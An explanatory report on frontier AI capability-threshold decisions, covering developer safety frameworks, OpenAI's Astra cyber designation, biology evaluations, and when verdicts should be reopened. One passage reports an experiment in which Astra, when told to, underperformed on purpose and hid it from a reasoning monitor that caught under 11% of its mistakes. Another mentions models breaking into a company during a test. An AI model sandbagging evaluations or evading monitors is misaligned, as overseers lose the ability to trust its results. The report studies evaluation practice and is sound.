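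Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

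The consequences of a positive finding are also less automatic at Anthropic than they once were. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. It now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

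Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) sets alert thresholds for its early-warning tests below the "critical capability levels" that concern the company, so that models can be caught before they reach those levels. Reaching an alert threshold does not count as a finding that the model has the capability, but it leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, which may include putting release or development on hold. If a model reaches a critical level, a governance body within the company must accept a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release.

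Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, assesses models in two stages. Benchmarks are used as leading indicators, and a worrying result leads to a deeper assessment that rates the capability as low, medium, high or critical. Executives or their delegates make the final decision about the riskier models, and they rely largely on their own judgement in borderline cases.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a rule for handling doubt. Developers that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk, decide which would be unacceptable, and leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. They run lighter tests at set points during development, but must complete a full assessment before a model goes on the market, normally with independent evaluators. The developer still makes the decision and reports its reasoning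 to the EU's AI Office.

A safety margin makes a doubtful result count as positive if it falls close enough to the unacceptable tier. But the Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so a developer confident in its tests could choose a small one.

Developers are adapting their documents to these rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law. It has sections on risk tiers and on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and it covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. They also found that most frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision, and use phrases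 such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Such wording would make it hard to prove that a company had broken its commitments.

### The Astra case

OpenAI's investigation of Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, took 25 days to get from a doubtful result to a confirmed one. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

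OpenAI immediately introduced isolated test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It had told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The assessment was still preliminary, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted three days later.

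These precautions delayed work and raised computing costs. On 18 August OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work, which included all use of Astra with tools. Some of the delay arose because OpenAI was also tightening security after other models broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July.

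OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes later testing on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known security flaws in the software that runs code inside a web browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for progress. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra had encountered some of these flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. The benchmark counted this as a success, although it didn't show that the model could work out how to exploit an unfamiliar flaw.

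The company therefore built an internal version with 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra couldn't have memorised these from a public description, so they are better evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

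The new benchmark still gave Astra known flaws, whereas the Critical level concerns unknown ones. For the final stage, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of widely used, well-protected software, including a browser and the core of an operating system, and told it to find a way to break into it. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra could use the internet and up to 64 copies of itself.

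After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the released product. If they had stopped there, they would have confirmed the capability on a target that was too easy. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

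OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

### How well the evidence fits the definition

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is being able to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened (specially protected against attack) real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human intervention. The second is being able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI doesn't say outright which condition Astra met, but its summary and most of its evidence closely follow the first.

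| Part of the first condition | Best published evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks using unknown flaws | Expert-supervised tests on a browser and an operating system | OpenAI withholds the product names and methods |
| Hardened real-world systems | An official browser release and a hardened operating system | An outside evaluator saw no success on fully hardened targets |
| Many systems | Two detailed cases, plus successes in outside tests | No count of the hardened targets tried |
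| All severity levels | Several severe flaws | No breakdown by severity |
| No human intervention | Experts could not guide the work | They did tell Astra to switch to the official release |

The evidence for working attacks is strong because a genuine break-in would still count even if there were failures elsewhere. The request to switch to the official release is a small exception to the rule against intervention, since it specified which target Astra should attack but not how.

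The "many" requirement is harder to meet, because two successes can't establish it on their own and OpenAI doesn't report how many other hardened targets Astra attempted. The company has some broader evidence from another internal test, in which all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Astra succeeded against 10 of the 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol against one. But those targets were modelled on components of OpenAI's own systems, and the company does not rely on any one of them for its security.

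The security company Irregular tested Astra independently. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Irregular's result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave the model web access, its highest reasoning setting and long runs. Irregular and OpenAI may also mean different things by "hardened". Still, the outside test was negative on a central part of the definition. OpenAI was right to give more weight to its own successes, but readers have to trust its account of the targets.

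They will eventually be able to check some of it. OpenAI and Irregular reported the flaws they found to the maintainers of the affected software, who can confirm that the flaws are real. Once the maintainers have fixed them, OpenAI could publish the product names and configurations. Until then, secrecy protects people who use the software, so some of the delay is justified.

OpenAI's strictest internal controls already applied to Astra when the company knew only that the model might be Critical, so confirming the result affected those controls less than one might expect. Its rules for development were less settled. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still promising the update. On 28 August, after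 introducing new safety and security requirements, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. It designated Astra Critical four days later. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. That judgment may have been right, but it relied on standards the company had developed during the same few weeks.

OpenAI has since begun to require more than a finding about capability. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any major reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before public release. In these reviews, OpenAI asks whether the protections are sufficient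 for the model's capabilities and access. It can therefore hold back a model whose capabilities are no longer in dispute, and says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.

### Safeguards without a confirmed result

OpenAI has often acted without confirming that a model had crossed a threshold. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer on a user's behalf, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as having High capability in cybersecurity. In both cases the company added safeguards without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

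These designations were precautionary and a sensible use of the action threshold. OpenAI's framework doesn't list precautionary designations among the possible outcomes of a capability review, but the list isn't meant to be exhaustive.

Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It uses four tests of laboratory knowledge for this decision, each with an indicative threshold. Three of the thresholds are based on the 80th percentile of a group of experts, and the one for tacit knowledge is based on the experts' consensus answers.

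| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refused or only partly answered many of the questions. OpenAI counts these responses as correct, which gives the highest score the model could plausibly have achieved. Scored this way, Astra exceeds three of the four thresholds, but on its raw scores it exceeds only two. OpenAI's method therefore treats some doubtful results as positive.

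Counting every refusal as correct is generous to the model, but excluding refusals, which is more neutral, leads to the same conclusion here. On the tacit-knowledge test, refusals account for the gap of about 27 percentage points between the two scores. Astra got about 86% of the remaining questions right (63.3/73.3), which is still above the threshold.

OpenAI says that further laboratory trials "may ultimately change this conclusion". It also suspects that two of the tests Astra passed have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models, and is considering retiring them. The High designation in biology is therefore based on screening tests that OpenAI doesn't fully trust, with no confirmed result to replace them.

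Biology differs from cybersecurity partly in how long the reference tests take. Experts can confirm an attack on a browser in a few days by running it, but a developer would need a long laboratory trial to confirm that a model helps novices make a biological weapon. OpenAI does not urgently need the answer if it is willing to keep the High safeguards in the meantime.

But if a developer labels a model "High" as a precaution and doesn't publish a probability, outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly failed a few screening tests or almost certainly has the capability.

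Anthropic took a different approach when its assessment of a model's ability to automate AI research left room for doubt. Its policy at the time required a detailed case about the risks from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) once a model crossed a threshold for this ability. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was increasingly hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

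The advantage of this approach over a precautionary designation is that Anthropic reported what it believed, that the model was below the threshold, and still did much of the work that a positive finding would have required. But a report on risk reduces the risk only if it leads the company to change something, whereas OpenAI's precautionary designations came with safeguards.

### Negative findings in biology

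OpenAI also concluded that Astra was not Critical in biology and chemistry. It used four tests in which the model had to predict the results of biological experiments, such as how well altered proteins would work. Astra stayed below all four indicative thresholds. Its closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on that test was almost exactly the same. On another test, Astra scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75.

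Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary. It drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts to set them, and it expects to change both the thresholds and the methods. OpenAI reduced one common source of false negatives by also testing a version of the model trained not to refuse.

The tests also don't cover the whole definition of Critical. Difficulty with biological prediction is some evidence that the model couldn't help an expert create a new kind of threat. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model could make a known agent without human help, which would also count as Critical but doesn't require designing anything new. The nonprofit SecureBio, which tested Astra for OpenAI, included tasks that the model had to carry out by itself on a computer and saw improvements on some of them, but none of the tests measured whether Astra could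 run a laboratory.

Another finding in the same document makes the negative results harder to trust. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was trying to underperform secretly.

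Astra did this only when instructed to, so the experiment isn't evidence that it deliberately underperformed on the biology tests, but it removes one reason to be confident that it didn't. Deliberate underperformance couldn't have produced the cybersecurity finding, because a model can't fake a working attack. To address the risk of deliberate underperformance, OpenAI's framework recommends either eliciting capabilities in a way that overcomes it or using a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. Counting refusals as correct provides such an estimate when a model openly refuses, but not when it deliberately gives wrong answers.

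Anthropic's 2026 system cards also report a negative finding on novel chemical and biological weapons. The June card, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, can look contradictory because Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the threshold.

The two statements are consistent because the threshold requires more than help. Under the current policy, a model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle. Anthropic spells out what this means:

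- The team using the model is well resourced, for example with millions of dollars and people with recent PhDs from leading programmes.
- With the model, the team could complete the whole process, from designing a weapon to deploying it.
- Without the model, it would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people. The comparison is with a world that has only the AI models of 2023.
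- The weapon could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

A model could save such a team months of work, but the team might still need the specialist. In that case, the model would provide significant uplift without crossing the threshold.

The usual uplift trial measures how much a model helps, so it can't show whether the model has crossed this threshold. To test whether a model can substitute for a specialist, evaluators would need to compare teams that have the model with teams that have a specialist. If the teams with a specialist did much better on a realistic but harmless project, the model would not be a substitute. If the two groups did about equally well, and both clearly did better than teams with neither, it might be. Such a trial would be difficult to run because it would need many specialists, and very few exist. Evaluators are more likely to ask specialists to judge the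 model's work, which is cheaper but relies on their opinion of whether a capable team could have fixed the model's mistakes.

In Anthropic's virology trial with Mythos Preview, the assisted plans were much better but still contained critical failures. That is the pattern to expect from a model that helps a lot without replacing a specialist. But a well-funded team of scientists might notice and correct some of those failures, so the result doesn't settle whether such a team would still need a specialist.

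The wording of the threshold also matters because Anthropic has changed it. In March 2025 it introduced a threshold for capabilities that could "substantially uplift" weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. It revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, about two weeks before the June card, to "better track the threat model of concern".

Under the 2025 wording, Anthropic would have found it much harder to explain why a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers was still below the threshold. Anthropic may be right that the new threshold is better, since speeding up a team that could already succeed is less alarming than making success possible for teams that would otherwise fail. But a developer that changes a threshold shortly before using it should say what the verdict would have been under the old wording, so that readers can tell how much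 of a negative finding is due to the model's limits and how much to the new definition.

The finding had limited consequences for ordinary users. Anthropic had already blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses and to tell policymakers about likely routes to a weapon. The consequences for security could be larger. For models over this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect model weights against even well-resourced thieves, but it doesn't promise to do so alone.

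### What readers can judge

STREAM, a 2025 standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, sets out what developers should report about their chemical and biological evaluations: how a test relates to the threat, how its makers built and scored it, how evaluators elicited the model's performance, what the results were, how people performed on the same test, and how the developer interpreted the results. Developers should also report which results would have changed their conclusion.

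OpenAI's account of Astra's High designation does fairly well by this standard. Readers can see how many questions each test contained, who wrote them and how refusals affected the score. They can also see how many experts Astra was compared with, which ranges from 12 to 36 on the three tests with a percentile threshold. SecureBio, an outside organisation that wrote the virology questions, ran them on a pre-release version of Astra and roughly reproduced one of the most worrying results. Excluding refusals, Astra scored 57.8%, between OpenAI's two figures of 55.8% and 63.1%.

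The decision that Astra was not Critical in biology is harder to judge. OpenAI describes the tests and their thresholds, but it bases the thresholds mainly on expert opinion about what would be worrying and doesn't report how well human experts do on the same tasks. Astra was below all four thresholds, but OpenAI doesn't say how many it would have had to exceed to change the decision. One might have been enough, or OpenAI might have responded with more tests, so readers can't tell how close Astra came to a different decision.

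For its threshold, Anthropic would help readers most by reporting what evidence would show that a model can substitute for a leading specialist. If the company only describes the model's mistakes, readers can't tell whether fewer mistakes would have changed the verdict. A new model will nearly always make some mistakes, so a developer that hasn't set a standard in advance could keep citing them as reasons the threshold is still some way off.

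Some of the relevant evidence would be dangerous to publish, because a detailed account of what the model got wrong could help someone correct the errors. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact its risk reports and provides for outside reviewers. These reviewers could compare the full evidence with the published conclusion. For readers to benefit, the reviewers would need to say publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the decision to stop, and whether they would have stopped at the same point.

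STREAM was written for chemistry and biology, but its question about what would have changed the conclusion is just as useful for Astra's cybersecurity result. OpenAI's experts could have stated in advance how many hardened systems would count as "many". The published cases would meet a threshold of two, but with a threshold of ten, OpenAI would have had strong evidence of a dangerous capability and good reason to restrict the model, but not yet a confirmed finding under its own definition.

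## When a settled question has to be reopened

OpenAI's conclusion that Astra was not Critical in biology rests on tests of particular versions of the model, with the prompts and tools that evaluators had in 2026. Any such verdict applies only to one model, elicitation method, set of tools and population of users. If any of these changes, the verdict may no longer hold, even if the evaluators made no mistakes.

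Suppose a model fails a hacking test in March and passes it in September because someone has written better software for it to work with. The March verdict was right about what people could do with the model at the time. But if the evaluators instead discover in September that a network fault blocked every attack during the March test, the verdict never had any support. The developer has to test the model again in both cases, and in the second it also has to recheck every other model that took the test.

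### What can undo a negative verdict

Further training is the most obvious reason to test again. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required it to run a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met this standard if either its "effective compute" had increased fourfold or six months of improvements in fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the increase in training computation that would normally produce it. Anthropic counted the fine-tuning and elicitation improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure them.

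A model with three times the effective compute after five months met neither trigger, although gains from better training and better elicitation can combine. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a full assessment.

Better prompts and tools can make an old model more dangerous without further training. Stelling and colleagues point out that developers may therefore need to update their safeguards even if the model's own capabilities stay the same.

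Users change too. Vaccaro and colleagues list training with the model and repeated use among the factors most likely to increase uplift. The beginners in the 153-person laboratory trial had four hours of training in using models. Someone who has used a model every day for a year may get much more help from it. A developer can also change who the users are, for example by giving specialists a version with fewer restrictions.

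An unconfirmed report of success outside the laboratory may be enough to reopen a verdict. After a positive screen and a negative reference test, the hypothetical developer's model had a 14% chance of being dangerous. Suppose there is then a credible report that someone has used the model to do what the trial's beginners couldn't, and that such a report is ten times as likely if the model is dangerous than if it isn't. The probability that the model is dangerous rises to 62%. For a model that had passed both tests, it would rise from 0.4% to only 3.5%. A 3.5% chance would still justify a restriction if a miss were 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it were 4 times as bad.

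A flaw in a test removes the evidence the test provided, but it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous. If the hypothetical developer learns that its trial was broken, the probability returns to 44%, where it stood after the benchmark. If the benchmark was broken and the trial was sound, the probability falls to about 5%, because the negative trial now lowers it from the original 20%. The developer can make these corrections only if it kept the probability from each stage.

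### What can undo a positive verdict

Later failures don't cancel a genuine success. To overturn a positive verdict, evaluators usually have to show that the success wasn't genuine, perhaps because the model had seen the answer or the target lacked its normal protections.

A finding that a model provides uplift can also stop being true because other resources improve. If anyone can get equally good help from a freely available model, withholding the tested model achieves little. OpenAI and Anthropic prevent this in some of their thresholds by comparing a model with what people had in 2021 or 2023. A fixed baseline may keep a model restricted after its help has become commonplace. But a moving baseline has a worse problem, since each company's release makes the next company's model look less dangerous. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors,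 and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

Developers can also change the model or its safeguards, as Amazon did after its radiological finding. If someone removed the new protections, the original finding would apply again.

A precautionary designation is the easiest positive finding to reverse, because the developer never established that the model had the capability. A negative result from a sufficiently sensitive test would be a good reason to lift it.

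### Leaving room for later improvement

A developer can make a negative verdict stay valid longer by clearing only models that fall well below the threshold. Stelling and colleagues recommend such safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a margin of this kind. To clear a model, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". In a footnote, Anthropic explained that this included "headroom" in case someone modified the model through the company's own fine-tuning products, or stole it and improved it, in the months after testing. For the automation of AI research, the margin was an easier task. Anthropic would consider both thresholds in that area ruled out if a model couldn't carry out a wide range of two- to eight-hour software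 tasks.

The right size for the margin is hard to know. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold corresponds to a score of 70 on some test and the score could be wrong by 4 points. Better prompts and tools add 1.5 points a month, and the developer will test again in six months. It needs a margin of 4 + (6 × 1.5), or 13 points, so it should clear only models that score below 57. If the improvement is actually 3 points a month, the margin has to be 22 points and the cut-off drops to 48. Choosing the larger margin to be safe has a drawback, because many harmless models might score between 48 and 57 and would not be cleared.

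Anthropic admitted that estimating these future effects was "very difficult given the state of research today". It asked its staff for informal forecasts of how much results would improve before the next round of testing. Developers could check such forecasts by retesting old models with new tools. After a few years, they would have some data on how much results improve each month.

Even good data wouldn't provide a safe margin for a model whose weights are public. The developer can test it again but can't withdraw it, so the margin has to cover every improvement for as long as people use the model. At 1.5 points a month, a 13-point margin lasts six months.

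The four main sections of Anthropic's July 2026 policy contain neither the headroom wording nor the fourfold and six-month triggers. Anthropic now commits to publishing a risk report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, so older verdicts come up for review on a schedule. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public.

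The rule for released models requires a new analysis only when there is a new release, so it wouldn't require one if outsiders found a much better way to prompt an existing model. The next scheduled report could be up to six months away. Anthropic still considers stolen and modified weights, but it does so when it recommends safeguards for models over a threshold. Regular review can largely replace a margin if the developer can still restrict the model, but it can't help with a copy that someone has already stolen.

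### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Developers can't run a new uplift trial for every update, so Vaccaro and colleagues would forecast uplift from benchmark scores and keep trials with people for spot checks and worrying forecasts. They suggest a regression of the form

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift ratio (performance with the model divided by performance without it). Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the change in predicted uplift when that score rises by one point. The benchmarks would depend on the danger. For biology, they might combine graduate-level exams with a test of how reliably the model follows instructions.

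Vaccaro and colleagues offer this as a first step and haven't fitted it to data. In the following illustration, the invented developer has run trials on four earlier models:

| Model | Benchmark score | Uplift ratio in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1.1 |
| B | 50% | 1.4 |
| C | 60% | 1.4 |
| D | 70% | 1.7 |

The best-fitting line, with a constant term, is

predicted uplift = 0.41 + (0.018 × score)

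A new version scores 80%, so its predicted uplift is 1.85. The developer runs a trial only if the forecast exceeds 2, so it doesn't run one. But the forecast is based on only four trials, and its 95% prediction interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, so the new version could easily be over the limit. If the developer applied its rule to the upper end of the interval instead, every model that scored above 62% would need a trial, and the method would save little.

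Real results may be noisier than these. Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 2.1 from Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a study where people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. A later Anthropic study of the same kind of task found a ratio of 1.5 for that model, and only the first result was statistically significant.

The forecasts get worse when the benchmark saturates, with the best models all scoring near the maximum. A perfect score in this example gives a forecast of 2.21. If the developer had set its limit at 2.5, no model could trigger a trial, however much it helped people. With the limit at 2, every model that scores above about 88% triggers one, so the forecast no longer separates the models that need a trial from those that don't. If 15% of the benchmark's recorded answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores about 85%, and its forecast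 is 1.94, which is below the limit.

The relation between scores and uplift can also change from one generation of models to the next. Suppose models A to D could only exchange text with beginners, while a new model can watch them through a camera as they work and point out mistakes. The new model might also score 80% on the written benchmark but have an uplift ratio of 3. Or a developer might train a model on questions like those in the benchmark, which would raise its score without making it more useful in a laboratory.

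Vaccaro and colleagues intend the forecasts for minor model versions, which should reduce this problem, but the developer decides what counts as minor. The developer would do better to spot-check the first model with a new kind of ability, even when the forecast is low, than to choose models for spot checks at random.

### Getting more from a saturated benchmark

Two models may reach the same correct answer in very different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a paper by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations, tests whether transcripts of correct answers show which model is more capable.

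The researchers recreated saturation using past models. They took the models released in one half-year as references and tried to predict the capabilities of those released in the next. A question counted as saturated if the three best reference models all answered it correctly. The prediction methods received only correct transcripts from these easy questions. The researchers then compared the predictions with each new model's performance on the harder questions.

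The best method was pairwise judging, in which an AI model compares two transcripts and judges which suggests greater capability. The researchers used the reference models, whose capabilities they already knew, to convert these judgements into an estimate. Across 16 new models and four subjects, the results were:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline: assume each new model equals the average reference model | 1.37 |
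| Score each transcript separately | 1.01 |
| Compare transcripts by their numerical text representations | 1.01 |
| Use simple features such as length | 0.86 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the squared error by a factor of 5.3, so the typical error fell by a factor of about 2.3. The baseline is also easy to beat, because new models are usually better than the average model from the previous six months. A developer would want to know whether the transcripts predict capability better than extending the recent trend does.

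Pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity. In coding, it also beat the baseline on all six closed models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the judge couldn't see their reasoning. Hiding the reasoning generally made predictions much worse, raising the error in cybersecurity from 0.20 to 0.75.

In mathematics and science, where the researchers could test earlier periods, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten. The worst failure came in early 2025 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, the error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for other new ones, and the judge underestimated every reasoning model. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the error by only about half.

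That failure is worrying because developers most need a warning when a new kind of model appears. The method also predicts performance on harder questions, not uplift, so it can't replace a trial with people. But if the transcripts suggest that a new model is much more capable than its scores indicate, the developer has good reason to reopen an earlier verdict. Transcripts that suggest little change are weak reassurance, especially for a model trained in a new way.

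### How estimates fall behind

Test results can also lag behind capability because nobody has built good enough tests for the next level of danger. Bova and colleagues illustrate this with their mathematical model, in which danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, AI systems advance one level per time step, and the tests never give false alarms.

With highly sensitive tests at every level, evaluators detect the crossing half a step late on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, they are 1.5 steps late and have nearly a 10% chance of never detecting it.

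Bova and colleagues then suppose that good tests exist only up to level 6, just past the threshold. The chance of missing the crossing altogether is about 10% with the more sensitive tests and 40% with the less sensitive ones. With the less sensitive tests, the average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but only because the average excludes undetected crossings. A developer that judged its tests by how quickly they detected past crossings could therefore think the tests were improving when they were getting worse. If the threshold is above the level where good tests stop, the chance of missing it exceeds 80% with either kind of test. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for real tests.

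In this model, repeating an old test gives the same result, so evaluators can correct a miss only with new tests or tests for higher levels of danger. Real results vary from run to run, but rerunning a benchmark with the same prompts is still a poor way to reopen a verdict.

The lag can also lead developers to choose safety margins that are too small, because a forecast based on past underestimates will probably be too low as well. Bova and colleagues add that developers facing a deadline may dismiss early warnings as false alarms. The team waiting to release a model therefore shouldn't be the only one that can reopen a verdict about it.

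### What a verdict should record

Other people can tell that a verdict has lapsed only if they know what it depended on. The invented developer could publish a record like this:

| What to record | The developer's entry | When to reopen the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The March version, with unpublished weights | The developer trains it further, or the weights leak |
| Elicitation and tools | Refusals switched off; a chat window and web search | Someone gets clearly better results with other prompts or tools |
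| Users | Beginners working for several weeks | Specialists get access, or beginners gain much more experience |
| Threshold | The exact wording and the date of the policy | The developer changes the definition or the baseline |
| Probability of danger | 20% before testing, 44% after the benchmark, 14% after the trial | Someone finds a flaw in either test, or reports a success in the field |
| Margin | Room for 1.5 points of improvement a month | Retests show faster improvement |
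| Expiry | Six months after the trial | The date passes, even if nothing else seems to have changed |

The exact wording of the threshold is easy to overlook. Anthropic's change log lists five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so "below the threshold" could mean different things in spring and summer. Stelling and colleagues warn that without change logs and reasons for each change, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is sensible or weakens a commitment.

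Reopening a verdict may mean repeating only part of the investigation. If the invented developer gives virologists access to its model, the trial with beginners is still good evidence about beginners, so only the virologists need a new test. If the developer finds that refusals were switched on during both the benchmark and the trial, it has to repeat both. The record should also specify which restrictions apply until the new result arrives. Otherwise the developer may have to decide in a hurry, with customers already using the model.
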